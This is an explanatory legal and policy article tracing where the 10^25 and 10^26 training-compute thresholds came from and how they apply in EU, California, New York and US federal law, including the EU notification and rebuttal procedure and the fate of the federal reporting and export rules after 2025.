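# Training-compute thresholds in EU, California and New York law since the 2025 federal rescission

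## Why laws count training operations, and where 10^25 and 10^26 came from (2023–2024)

A compute threshold is an amount of arithmetic, set in law, above which training an AI model places extra duties on its developer. The EU's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, sets its threshold at 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set theirs ten times higher, at 10^26 (Sexton, *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, Third Way think tank, 2026). Compute thresholds first entered US law through President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Donald Trump revoked in January 2025.

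Both figures date from the last months of 2023. The surviving explanations cover how lawmakers decided what to measure much better than how they decided where to set the thresholds.

### Operations, and operations per second

The models these laws cover consist largely of parameters, adjustable numbers that can run to hundreds of billions. Training sets their values by repeatedly passing text or other data through the model, comparing its predictions with the data, and adjusting the parameters to reduce the error. Nearly all of this is addition and multiplication, and each addition or multiplication is a floating-point operation, or FLOP ("floating-point" is the format computers usually use for numbers that are not whole). Biden's order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defines the term slightly more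 broadly, as any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers, and its threshold also counts whole-number operations.

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. It differs from operations per second, often written FLOP/s, which measures how fast a chip or a data centre works. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled, which makes operations per second the car's speed.

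Biden's order set one threshold for models, 10^26 operations in total, and another for computing clusters (groups of machines networked together in one data centre), 10^20 operations per second. A cluster exactly at the second threshold, running at its theoretical maximum, would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations. At a more realistic 40% of the maximum, it would need about 29 days.

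People often confuse total operations with operations per second, partly because "FLOPs" can be read as either. ABC News' September 2024 story *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* gives the American limit as 10^26 operations per second, while the Murphy Institute's copy of the same story correctly gives it as a total. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024), an otherwise careful account of the EU negotiations, has the same error as the ABC version in a footnote. A machine performing 10^26 operations per second would be a million times faster than the clusters the order singled out.

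Nobody counts the operations one by one. For language models, developers and researchers commonly use this estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data, a token being a word or a piece of one. The six comes from what happens to each token. On the way through the model, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working backwards to find out how each parameter should change costs about twice as much again, which makes four more. (Some models use only a fraction of their parameters on any given token, and for those N is the number in use.)

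Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which the company released for anyone to download in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. So:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

That is nearly four times the EU's threshold and well under half of the American one, so the same model exceeds the threshold in the EU but not in California.

A second method multiplies the number of chips by the speed each one actually achieves and by the seconds they ran. The two methods should roughly agree for a single training run. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that there is no agreed standard for what else to include in the total, and that published estimates usually cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large, broad set of data. The EU's total also includes later refinement of the model and the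 generation of artificial training data.

### What the two figures cost in 2024

In March 2024 Jack Clark, in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, turned both thresholds into money. Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, assumed that a developer rents Nvidia's H100, then the company's latest chip for AI, and trains a standard large generative model on it. For 10^26 his sum goes like this:

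- An H100 can perform about 2,000 trillion low-precision operations per second. At 40% efficiency, that leaves 8 × 10^14 per second, or 2.88 × 10^18 per hour.
- Dividing 10^26 by 2.88 × 10^18 gives about 34.7 million chip-hours.
- At $2 per chip-hour, the bill is $69.4 million.
- Training runs go wrong, so Clark multiplied by 1.5 to allow for bugs and cluster failures. The result is about $104 million.

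A training run of 10^25 operations would cost a tenth as much, about $10.4 million. The estimate depends a good deal on the chip. Before any allowance for failures, Clark calculated that 10^26 operations would cost $69 million with Nvidia's H100 and $119 million with the older A100, at 60% efficiency and 80 cents an hour.

These prices cover only rented computing. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) gives much higher figures for the total investment behind a model, €234 million at 10^25 and almost €2 billion at 10^26. The memo came from an advocacy group that wanted stricter rules than the negotiators were then considering. Its figures include buying the chips, on the reasoning that cloud companies often have no cluster big enough to rent out for a frontier run, as well as other hardware, a year of salaries and electricity. A developer that can rent would pay something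 like Clark's price, while one building its own data centre would pay something closer to The Future Society's figure.

Clark's number may be a floor. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said GPT-4 cost "much more" than $100 million to develop. The Future Society estimated that model's training compute at 2.1 × 10^25 operations, which would cost about $22 million at Clark's rates, though OpenAI trained GPT-4 before the H100 was widely available, and developing a model involves far more than one run. In early 2025 the European Commission's Q&A *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* put the cost of a model at 10^25 operations in the tens of millions of euros. These figures reflect costs at the time. As chips improve, the same number of operations costs less, so more developers can afford to exceed a fixed threshold.

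### The case for counting compute

A law about powerful models needs a way to identify them. Compute is one possible measure. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), a legal article, also lists scores on standard tests, revenue, number of users, how people use the model, and number of parameters. Lawmakers chose compute for three main reasons, which *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains in detail.

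Training compute roughly tracks a model's ability. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, in which a model makes fewer errors predicting unseen data as its compute increases, with data and parameters growing to match. Performance on real tasks improves less smoothly. Early versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, could barely do arithmetic, and the skill appeared rather suddenly at around 2 × 10^22 operations. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for a nearly right answer. Either way, the episode supports watching the largest models closely, but it also shows why regulators cannot use the operation count to predict which skills a particular model will have.

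A developer can also estimate training compute in advance, because the estimate above needs only the size of the model and the amount of data, and a company decides both before training starts. The Commission makes the same point in its questions and answers, saying that training takes so much planning and upfront allocation of computing resources that a company can tell before training ends whether its model will meet the threshold. Tests of ability can't be run until there is a model to test. They also lack an agreed method, so two competent evaluators may disagree about the same model, and a developer could tune a model to score just below a legal cutoff. Compute is harder to misreport, since cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour and an inspector could check a developer's total against the invoices.

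A compute threshold is also a crude test of whether a developer can afford to comply. Reaching it costs millions of dollars, so the law leaves out university groups, individual researchers and most start-ups without needing an explicit exemption for them.

Supporters made modest claims for the measure. Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the head of the law, describes training compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigned for compute-based rules, told reporters in 2024 that the number "by general consensus is sort of the best thing we have". There was no such consensus. The computer scientist Sara Hooker had argued that July that there was "no clear scientific support" for using compute as a stand-in for risk. Even accepting the whole case for compute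 doesn't justify one particular threshold over another. Training operations could also be counted and predicted for a threshold of 10^24 or 10^27, and a training run of either size would also be beyond the means of a university department.

### How 10^26 entered the executive order

The 10^26 figure was in circulation by July 2023, when *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed rules for the most capable models. Its 24 authors included researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI. The paper described one simple way to identify models with dangerous potential, which would be to presume it of any foundation model (a large model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) above some amount of compute, "for example 10^26 FLOP" (quoted in Kutterer).

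Biden signed his order on 30 October. Section 3(k) covers the models that worried the government, which it calls "dual-use foundation models". These have at least tens of billions of parameters and perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. Examples include helping non-experts make biological weapons and finding software flaws to attack. The definition does not mention compute, and nobody can check what a model can do before it exists.

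In section 4.2(b) of the order, Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for its reporting duties and to update them regularly. Until the Secretary did so, the duties would apply to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA.

Section 4.2(b) gives the number without a reason. The order does not refer to the July paper either, and a matching power of ten is weak evidence that one came from the other. According to ABC News, the drafters of such rules regarded the thresholds as an imperfect starting point for separating the best systems of the day from a next generation that might be more powerful. State Senator Scott Wiener, who carried a California bill with the same figure in 2024, wrote to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that 10^26 was "a clear way to exclude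 from safety testing requirements many models" that had already been tested and that, on the evidence so far, could not cause critical harm.

On that account, the order's threshold was meant to catch no model already on the market, and the counts support this. The Future Society found no private-sector model above 10^26 in December 2023. ABC News still knew of no publicly available one in September 2024, though it thought some companies had probably begun building them. The aim of excluding existing models explains why the threshold was above GPT-4's estimated compute, but not why it was about five times that estimate rather than two or fifty times. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* records that other proposals at the time used 10^27. The most likely explanation is that 10^26 was the lowest power of ten that no known model exceeded, but this is an inference from the numbers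 and is not stated in the order.

### How 10^25 came out of the Brussels negotiations

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI systems by use and had no compute test. It set strict rules for risky uses, such as those affecting health or basic rights. ChatGPT's arrival in late 2022 made this approach look incomplete, since one model could now serve thousands of uses. The European Parliament responded in June 2023 by proposing duties for the developers of all foundation models, whatever their size.

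The idea of tiers gained support that autumn in the trilogues, the closed talks in which Parliament, the Council of member states and the Commission agree a final text. *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?*, published by Tech Policy Press, reports that a deal seemed close after the session of 24 October. It would have placed the strictest duties on the most powerful models, most of them from outside Europe. Compute was already under discussion as the dividing line. In a paper it circulated in October, Google (2023) called thresholds based on compute, training data or user numbers unsuitable. The plan nearly collapsed in November, when Germany, France and Italy, under pressure from their own AI companies, backed self-regulation through a code of conduct. The Commission responded with a weaker text that kept the tiers, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing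 (2023).

Kutterer writes that compute entered the legislative debate late, and that negotiators considered figures from 10^21 to 10^26. Her source for the range is The Future Society's memo, which described the thresholds as "hotly debated". The top of that range is a hundred thousand times the bottom. The same memo includes a count of existing models, which shows what was at stake in each step:

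| Threshold | Private-sector models above it, December 2023 | Rented compute, March 2024 (Clark) | Total investment per model (The Future Society) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 10 | not calculated | €61 million |
| 10^25 | 2 | $10.4 million | €234 million |
| 10^26 | 0 | $104 million | €1,993 million |

The two models above 10^25 came from OpenAI and, subject to confirmation, the start-up Inflection. A threshold of 10^24 also covered models from Anthropic, Baidu, Google and Microsoft, bringing the number of developers to six. The Future Society called for binding requirements from 10^24 upwards, arguing that compliance would add only 1.34% to the cost of a model that size.

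Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM, 2023) proposed a different measure for the upper tier: a model's demonstrated effect on society. The evidence would include customers, users and the number of applications built on the model, and the EU's new AI Office would set the level. This would have tied the duties to actual reach, but delayed them until a model was already in wide use, and the centre conceded that several of its measures were hard to track. *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (2024), CRFM's later comparison of the two texts, noted that the final Act had made compute the default instead.

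The 10^25 figure became public in the last week of negotiations. On 7 December, Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) relayed a report by the news site Euractiv on a compromise document that would automatically classify any model trained with more than 10^25 operations as "systemic". Negotiators reached political agreement the next day. The Act as adopted presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

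That definition partly explains why the EU's figure is lower than the American one. Biden's order was aimed at models that nobody had released. The EU's upper tier was for the most advanced models at any given time, and in December 2023 those already existed. A threshold of 10^26 would have left the tier empty when it was agreed, while 10^25 covered GPT-4 and very little else. The Commission's questions and answers fit this reading. They say the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, which at the time of writing came from "a handful of companies". *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* names GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra among the models the threshold covers, and Llama 3.1 405B joined them in 2024.

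Recital 111 justifies an "initial threshold" in operations but does not explain why it is 10^25, and the Commission's questions and answers do not connect that figure with any measured danger. Within weeks of the deal, Kutterer pointed out that the July 2023 paper had suggested 10^26 as a sign of "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". She said it was unclear whether the Act's "high-impact capabilities" meant the same thing, or how a figure ten times lower related to them. She also expected any fixed threshold to become less useful as smaller models improved.

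Clark worried about how many models the EU would have to deal with, and predicted that it would end up regulating far more companies and systems than it had expected when it drafted the law. He wrote in March 2024 that very few companies had spent $100 million on a single training run, but that many had spent more than $10 million, and he guessed that France's Mistral was among the latter. Fifteen months later, at least 30 models had crossed 10^25, according to a count by the research group Epoch AI that Sexton cites.

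## What the federal government withdrew in 2025, and what that left standing

Under Biden's executive order, the main consequence of exceeding the 10^26 threshold was that developers had to tell the Commerce Department what they were doing. The reporting section required no licence, set no minimum safety standard and gave the department no power to stop a training run. Trump revoked the order before Commerce had turned the duty into a lasting regulation. A second federal rule used the same threshold to control exports of finished models, and withdrawing it took much longer.

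### Who had to report, and what

Section 4.2(a) of the order, which the White House (2023) issued on 30 October, is an instruction to the Secretary of Commerce. Within 90 days, the Secretary was to require reports from any company developing a potential dual-use foundation model, or showing an intent to develop one. The reports had to cover:

- current and planned training, including the physical and digital security around it
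- who owned and held the model's weights (its trained parameters), and how the company protected them
- how the model performed in red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model fail or do harm, and what the company had done in response

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, was to write guidance for those tests. Until it did, companies that had tested for certain dangers, such as helping non-state actors obtain biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, and self-replication, had to report the results.

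The duty to report computing clusters was broader, applying to anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large enough cluster, including individuals and companies that trained no models themselves. They had to report the cluster's existence, location and computing power. To count, a cluster had to reach the order's threshold of 10^20 operations per second, and its machines had to be linked at more than 100 gigabits per second. With a list of such clusters, the government would know where the largest training runs could take place, even if the developers renting the machines had reported nothing.

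Section 4.2(c) also directed Commerce to propose a rule requiring American cloud companies to report when a foreign customer used their machines to train a large model that could help with malicious hacking.

### Why a defence-supply law covered AI models

Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950 to demand information from private companies. The Act, which is meant to ensure that American industry can supply the military, lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of what the country's industry can produce. Executive Order 13603 had already delegated this power to the Commerce Department, which passed it to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

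BIS explained its reasoning in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024). It said that makers of aircraft, missile launchers and cybersecurity software already used AI, so the government needed to know how many American companies could build the most capable models, whether those models were reliable enough for military products, and how well companies protected them from attack. The government also had to prepare the defence industry for adversaries who might use such models to develop weapons. This last concern explains how a law about military supply came to cover tests for biological weapons. The Act makes companies' answers confidential, unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence.

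### The September 2024 proposal

BIS sent companies a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline. The order called for information "on an ongoing basis", however, and in September BIS proposed a permanent system. It would have worked like this:

1. Every quarter, a company would email BIS if it had carried out a training run above 10^26 operations or acquired a large cluster, or planned to do either within six months.
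2. BIS would send back questions on the subjects listed in the order, and the company would have 30 days to answer.
3. The company would have 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to respond to follow-up questions.
4. A company with nothing further to report would confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

The proposal covered American citizens, permanent residents and organisations, along with anyone located in the United States. It also changed several of the order's technical conditions:

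| | Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | Commerce proposal (September 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Any model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Any training run using more than 10^26 operations |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations | Same threshold, in a separate survey |
| Cluster's maximum speed | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second, "without sparsity" |
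| Network speed within the cluster | More than 100 gigabits per second | More than 300 gigabits per second |
| Timing | "Ongoing" | Quarterly, looking six months ahead |

By specifying "without sparsity", BIS ruled out using the higher maximum speed that manufacturers often advertise, which a chip can reach only when many of the numbers are zero and it can skip them. BIS also specified that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, as in the 6 × N × D estimate.

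The move from models to training runs was less clear. BIS defined training to include both pre-training and later fine-tuning, but did not say whether to add together successive runs on the same model. A developer that used 6 × 10^25 operations in each of two runs could have argued that neither crossed the threshold, although the model's total was 1.2 × 10^26.

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, a wide range given that it had surveyed the industry less than eight months earlier. It estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours per company if there were 15. It also wrote that the 10^26 threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use", so reports at that point would have been mostly about plans.

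Comments closed on 11 October 2024, and BIS did not adopt the rule before Trump took office. The rule would have become section 702.7 of the department's regulations, but part 702 still ended at section 702.6 on 20 July 2026, according to the eCFR's *Title 15*, the government's continuously updated online edition. There is no sign of a final rule or of a formal notice withdrawing the proposal.

### The revocation of 20 January 2025

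On his first day in office, Trump revoked Biden's AI order, one of 78 orders and memoranda listed in the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025). Its statement of purpose criticises diversity programmes, border policy and climate policy but does not mention AI. Trump also told two of his senior advisers to review agencies' actions under the revoked orders and to rescind, replace or amend them where appropriate.

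Three days later, the White House issued *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which was devoted to AI. According to the American Immigration Lawyers Association, it gave officials 180 days to identify actions taken under Biden's order that might conflict with American dominance in AI. The officials were then to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose doing so.

The revocation ended the reporting programme easily because little of it existed in regulation. Biden's order had told the Secretary what to demand, and companies had to report only what the Secretary demanded. From 20 January the Secretary had no instruction to demand anything, and no regulation required quarterly reports. If BIS had adopted section 702.7 before then, the duty to report quarterly would probably have remained in force until the department repealed it through a new rulemaking.

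Commerce kept its underlying power to survey companies, and could have sent the same ones another survey the day after the revocation. Trump's order did not affect any authority that agencies held by statute, and the orders he revoked did not include Executive Order 13603, which had delegated the Defense Production Act power. The department's general rules on industry surveys, including the duty to answer them, were still in place in July 2026.

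Section 4.2(c), on foreign customers of cloud companies, was based instead on a national emergency declared in 2015 over cyberattacks. Trump told Congress in March 2025 that this emergency remained in effect (White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025).

### The export rule that outlived its own withdrawal

Five days before Trump's inauguration, BIS had published a much more demanding rule based on the same number. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) dealt mainly with advanced chips, but it also added an export control on the weights of certain closed-weight models, whose developers do not publish the weights. The threshold for this control was 10^26 training operations. Weights matter for exports because anyone who has a copy can run the model without paying to train it.

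The export rule would have required a developer of such a model to get a licence before sending its weights abroad, in the cases it covered. Biden's executive order only required the developer to report. On paper, the export rule therefore gave the compute threshold its strongest legal effect in federal law.

Companies never had to comply with the rule, which took effect on 13 January 2025 but did not require compliance until 15 May. On 13 May Commerce announced that it had told its staff not to enforce the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive", and that it planned to formally rescind and replace it.

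A year after that announcement, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the export rule remained legally in effect until Commerce finished repealing it, although many accounts treat the announcement as the end of the rule. GAO issued the decision, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), at the request of Senator Elizabeth Warren. Commerce itself had told GAO that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. GAO also concluded that the promise not to enforce the rule was itself a rule, which Commerce had to submit to Congress. Holland & Knight (2026) explained that the non-enforcement policy could not formally take effect until Commerce did so.

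BIS had already sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026, under a rulemaking meant to rescind parts of the export framework, but it withdrew the rule on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). On 19 November 2026, BIS formally repealed most of the January 2025 framework, including the entry for model weights, in a rule mainly about Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026). The weights control had stayed in the regulations for 22 months after Trump took office, and for most of that time Commerce had publicly refused to enforce it.

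### What the government stopped learning

The largest loss was advance notice. Under the 2024 proposal, companies would have told Commerce about very large training runs up to six months before they began. They would also have regularly reported where the biggest clusters were and how they protected their model weights. BIS never adopted the proposal, so by January 2025 it had only the answers to its survey, which were going out of date.

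Voluntary agreements, which did not depend on the reporting duty, filled a different part of the gap. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. In June 2025 Commerce renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and kept voluntary testing as part of its work.

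Such testing lets the government's own experts examine a model, so in that respect they learn more than they would have under section 4.2 of Biden's order, which gave them a company's account of the company's own tests. But an agreement covers only the companies that sign it, and the government cannot learn about a rival's new data centre or a training run that has not started by testing a model.

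Trump extended the voluntary approach in June 2026 with *Executive Order 14409* (White House, 2026). Defense One (2026) reported that the order encourages companies to give the government access to their most advanced models 30 days before public release, down from 90 days in an earlier outline. The order also forbids agencies to require a licence or advance approval for AI products. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some of the order's tasks resemble those in Biden's order. But the timing differs, because a developer has usually finished most of the training 30 days before release, whereas the 2024 proposal would have required notice before training started.

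### Why the other thresholds stayed in force

None of this changed EU, California or New York law. An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot repeal a state statute. Federal law can displace state law when Congress passes a statute that does so, or when a state law conflicts with a valid rule that an agency made under powers from Congress. Trump's January order was neither a statute nor an agency rule, and it removed a federal requirement without imposing a new one on AI developers, so it created nothing that a state threshold could conflict with.

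Even the federal reporting system was not designed to keep the states out. In 2024, BIS stated that its proposal had no "federalism implications", meaning substantial effects on the states or on their relationship with the federal government. Trump later opposed state AI laws in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), where he said his administration had to work with Congress to create a national standard.

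California and New York enacted their thresholds after January 2025. Each legislature wrote 10^26 into its own statute instead of referring to Biden's order, so neither law depended on the rescinded order. California kept the order's phrase "integer or floating-point operations".

The EU's threshold had been law since 2024, as part of a regulation adopted by the European Parliament and the Council. The regulation applies to models placed on the EU market wherever their developers are based, so an American company that no longer had to report a model to Commerce could still have to notify the European Commission about it. The EU threshold is also lower, at a tenth of the compute that had triggered federal reporting.

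## The EU's 10^25 presumption: notification, rebuttal and the power to change the figure

The EU's AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) places extra duties on developers of models about as capable as the best in the world, and it uses training compute as evidence of that capability. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations qualifies, though the developer can dispute this. The European Commission can impose the same duties on a model that used less compute, and it can change the threshold without going through the full legislative process. In early December 2026 the threshold was still 10^25, and the Commission had been enforcing the duties for four months.

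### What 10^25 is evidence of

The Act's upper tier consists of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A general-purpose model, such as one behind a chatbot, can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Responsibility falls on the provider, roughly the company that develops the model and places it on the EU market.

Two definitions in Article 3 determine which models belong in the upper tier. High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models" (text from artificialintelligenceact.eu). Systemic risk is a risk specific to those capabilities that has a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

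The first definition compares a model with other models, so the standard rises as the best models improve. A model that was among the best in 2024 may be far behind two years later. It is also unclear how many models count as "the most advanced", or whether a model that matches them only at hacking has high-impact capabilities.

The European Commission's *Article 51*, an official online copy of the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, contains two routes into the upper tier:

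- The model has high-impact capabilities, judged with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks (standard tests of ability).
- The Commission decides that the model has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact, taking into account a list of criteria in Annex XIII.

Under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, which puts it on the first route, if its cumulative training compute is greater than 10^25 operations. The presumption is rebuttable, meaning that it holds unless the affected party shows otherwise. The burden is on the provider to show that its model is not among the best, so the Commission does not have to test every large model and prove that it is.

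The AI Act does not presume that a model below the threshold lacks high-impact capabilities. A model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations is in the upper tier if it has such capabilities, though someone has to establish that first.

### Notification, rebuttal and decision

Article 52 sets out the procedure. In the European Commission's *Article 52*, it runs as follows:

1. The provider notifies the Commission without delay, and at the latest two weeks after the model meets the first condition in Article 51 or after it becomes known that it will.
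2. The notification includes the information needed to show that the model meets the condition.
3. The provider may attach arguments that the model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics.
4. If the arguments are not well enough supported, the Commission rejects them and the model stays in the upper tier.
5. The Commission publishes a list of the models in the tier and keeps it up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

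The two weeks can start before training ends, or even before it begins, because a provider usually knows in advance how much compute it will use. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a summary of guidance the Commission issued in July 2025, the notification must contain an estimate of the compute and explain how the provider arrived at it, including any approximations. (GPAI is the usual abbreviation for general-purpose AI.)

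Early notice makes a rebuttal harder to prepare. Article 52 allows the provider to present its arguments "with its notification", when there may be no finished model to test. The guidelines accept both benchmark results and scaling laws as evidence. A provider could use scaling laws to predict that its model will be less capable than the best ones, perhaps because it uses an older design or poorer data, but such a forecast is weaker evidence than a test of the finished model.

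It is also unclear what the provider has to disprove. Article 52(2) covers a model that meets Article 51's condition of having high-impact capabilities but presents no systemic risk. On a literal reading, a provider could concede that its model is among the most capable and argue that it is safe anyway. The Commission's guidelines are narrower and require the rebuttal to rest on the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

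The narrower reading has some support in Article 3, which defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, so a model without them cannot pose systemic risk. That reading would seem to rule out arguments about good safeguards or a small number of customers. A provider making those arguments might have to persuade the EU's Court of Justice, since the Commission's guidelines do not bind the court.

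The extra duties continue to apply while the Commission considers a rebuttal, and Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer. A successful rebuttal isn't necessarily permanent, because the provider has to update the Commission if the facts behind it change materially or turn out to have been incomplete or incorrect.

### Designating a model below 10^25

The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after a formal alert from the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise on enforcement. Article 52(1) separately allows the Commission to designate a model that presents systemic risks if the provider failed to give notice of it.

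Annex XIII lists seven criteria. The first three, in Springlex's *Annex XIII* (2024), are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and training compute. The Commission may infer compute from other measures, such as the estimated cost of training, the time it took or the energy it consumed. The remaining criteria are:

- the kinds of input and output the model handles, such as text, images or biological sequences
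- benchmark results and other evaluations, including how autonomous the model is and which tools it can use
- the model's reach in the EU market
- the number of registered end users

A second presumption concerns reach. The Commission must presume that a model has a high impact on the market once its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. Reach is one of seven criteria, so this doesn't automatically put the model in the upper tier, but it gives the Commission grounds to act on a widely used model that is some way behind the most capable ones.

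Autonomy could matter more as companies build AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The European Commission has said in its FAQ that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive in a designation.

The two procedures put the burden on different parties:

| | Model above 10^25 | Model designated by the Commission |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the process | The provider's notification | The Commission's own initiative or a scientific panel alert |
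| Main evidence | Training compute | The Annex XIII criteria |
| Who has to make the case | The provider, to get out of the tier | The Commission, to put the model in |
| How to contest it | Arguments sent with the notification | A request for reassessment after six months |

A request for reassessment must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider has to wait another six months before asking again.

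The wording of Article 52(5) offers reassessment only for designated models, not for those that entered the tier through the presumption and later fell behind the most advanced models. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, will always exceed the current threshold. Meta could argue that this 2024 model no longer matches the most advanced ones, and it would probably be right under the Article 3 definition, but Article 52 sets no clear date or form for making that argument after notification.

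### No revenue test

None of these EU provisions depends on the provider's revenue. A start-up with no sales has the same extra duties as Google if each has a model in the upper tier. California and New York impose their heaviest duties only on developers that meet an annual revenue condition as well as the compute threshold.

User numbers can be a poor guide to revenue. A company that gives its model away might have 10,000 business users in the EU and earn almost nothing from them, while another might earn a lot from a few large customers and never reach 10,000. Annex XIII allows the Commission to consider what a model cost to train, but as a way of estimating compute, not of deciding whether the provider can afford the duties.

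A revenue test might miss a well-funded laboratory that has a powerful model but no product yet, while the EU's threshold covers the model as soon as it comes onto the EU market. But as compute gets cheaper, more small developers will have to comply with the EU rules or prepare a rebuttal.

### The duties and the fines

All providers of general-purpose models have to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content they used for training. For the upper tier, Article 55 adds further duties, which The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) also summarises. The provider must:

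- evaluate the model, including through adversarial (red-team) testing
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents
- protect the model against theft and misuse with adequate cybersecurity

Article 53 relieves some open-source models of part of the general documentation duties, but providers of upper-tier models do not get this relief.

Many providers follow the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which has a chapter on safety and security. The European Commission says most of the relevant providers have signed it. Signing gives them a recognised way to show that they comply, but it does not create a legal presumption that they do.

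The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A provider with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €300 million, while for one with €20 million the limit would be €15 million, or three-quarters of a year's sales. The same limits apply in both tiers, so entering the upper tier means more duties to breach, but not a higher maximum fine. (The limit of 7% that appears in some press reports is for practices the Act prohibits outright, such as harmful manipulation.)

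Turnover therefore matters in the EU system only once a provider has broken the rules. The maximum fine is never set below €15 million, so a small company can face a larger fine relative to its size than a large one.

### Two models on either side of the threshold

Suppose a company plans to train a general-purpose model with 2 × 10^25 operations for the EU market, and expects it to trail the best models on most tests. The company must still notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will exceed the 10^25 threshold.

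A provider can attach a rebuttal to the notification, with results from its earlier models, a forecast for the new one, and a comparison with the leading models on the same benchmarks. The comparison would need to cover dangerous skills as well as general ability. The Commission would face an awkward decision if a model trailed the leaders in writing and mathematics but matched them at finding software flaws, because the definition doesn't settle that case.

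If the Commission accepts the rebuttal, the company has only the ordinary duties for a general-purpose model. If the Commission rejects it or takes a long time to answer, the company must also meet the Article 55 duties, even if it is right about its model.

Suppose a second company trains a model that matches the best ones on the market using only 8 × 10^24 operations. It could have done this through distillation, for example, by training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. The model's training compute is 20% below the threshold, so the presumption does not apply.

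The second model still belongs in the upper tier, because Article 51(1)(a) covers any model with high-impact capabilities, whatever its compute. The duty to notify also depends on that condition, not directly on the compute figure. In its summary of Article 52, which is not legally binding, the Commission lists either reaching the compute threshold or having high-impact capabilities as a trigger for notification.

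Under the rules, the second company should also notify within two weeks. But it can justify not notifying much more easily than the first company could, because whether a model matches the best ones is a judgement about tests that the company may have chosen itself. If it doesn't notify, the Commission would have to notice the model and designate it, using the benchmark results and any user numbers. The scientific panel could prompt the Commission to do so. Until then, the company might release the model without doing any of the work that Article 55 requires.

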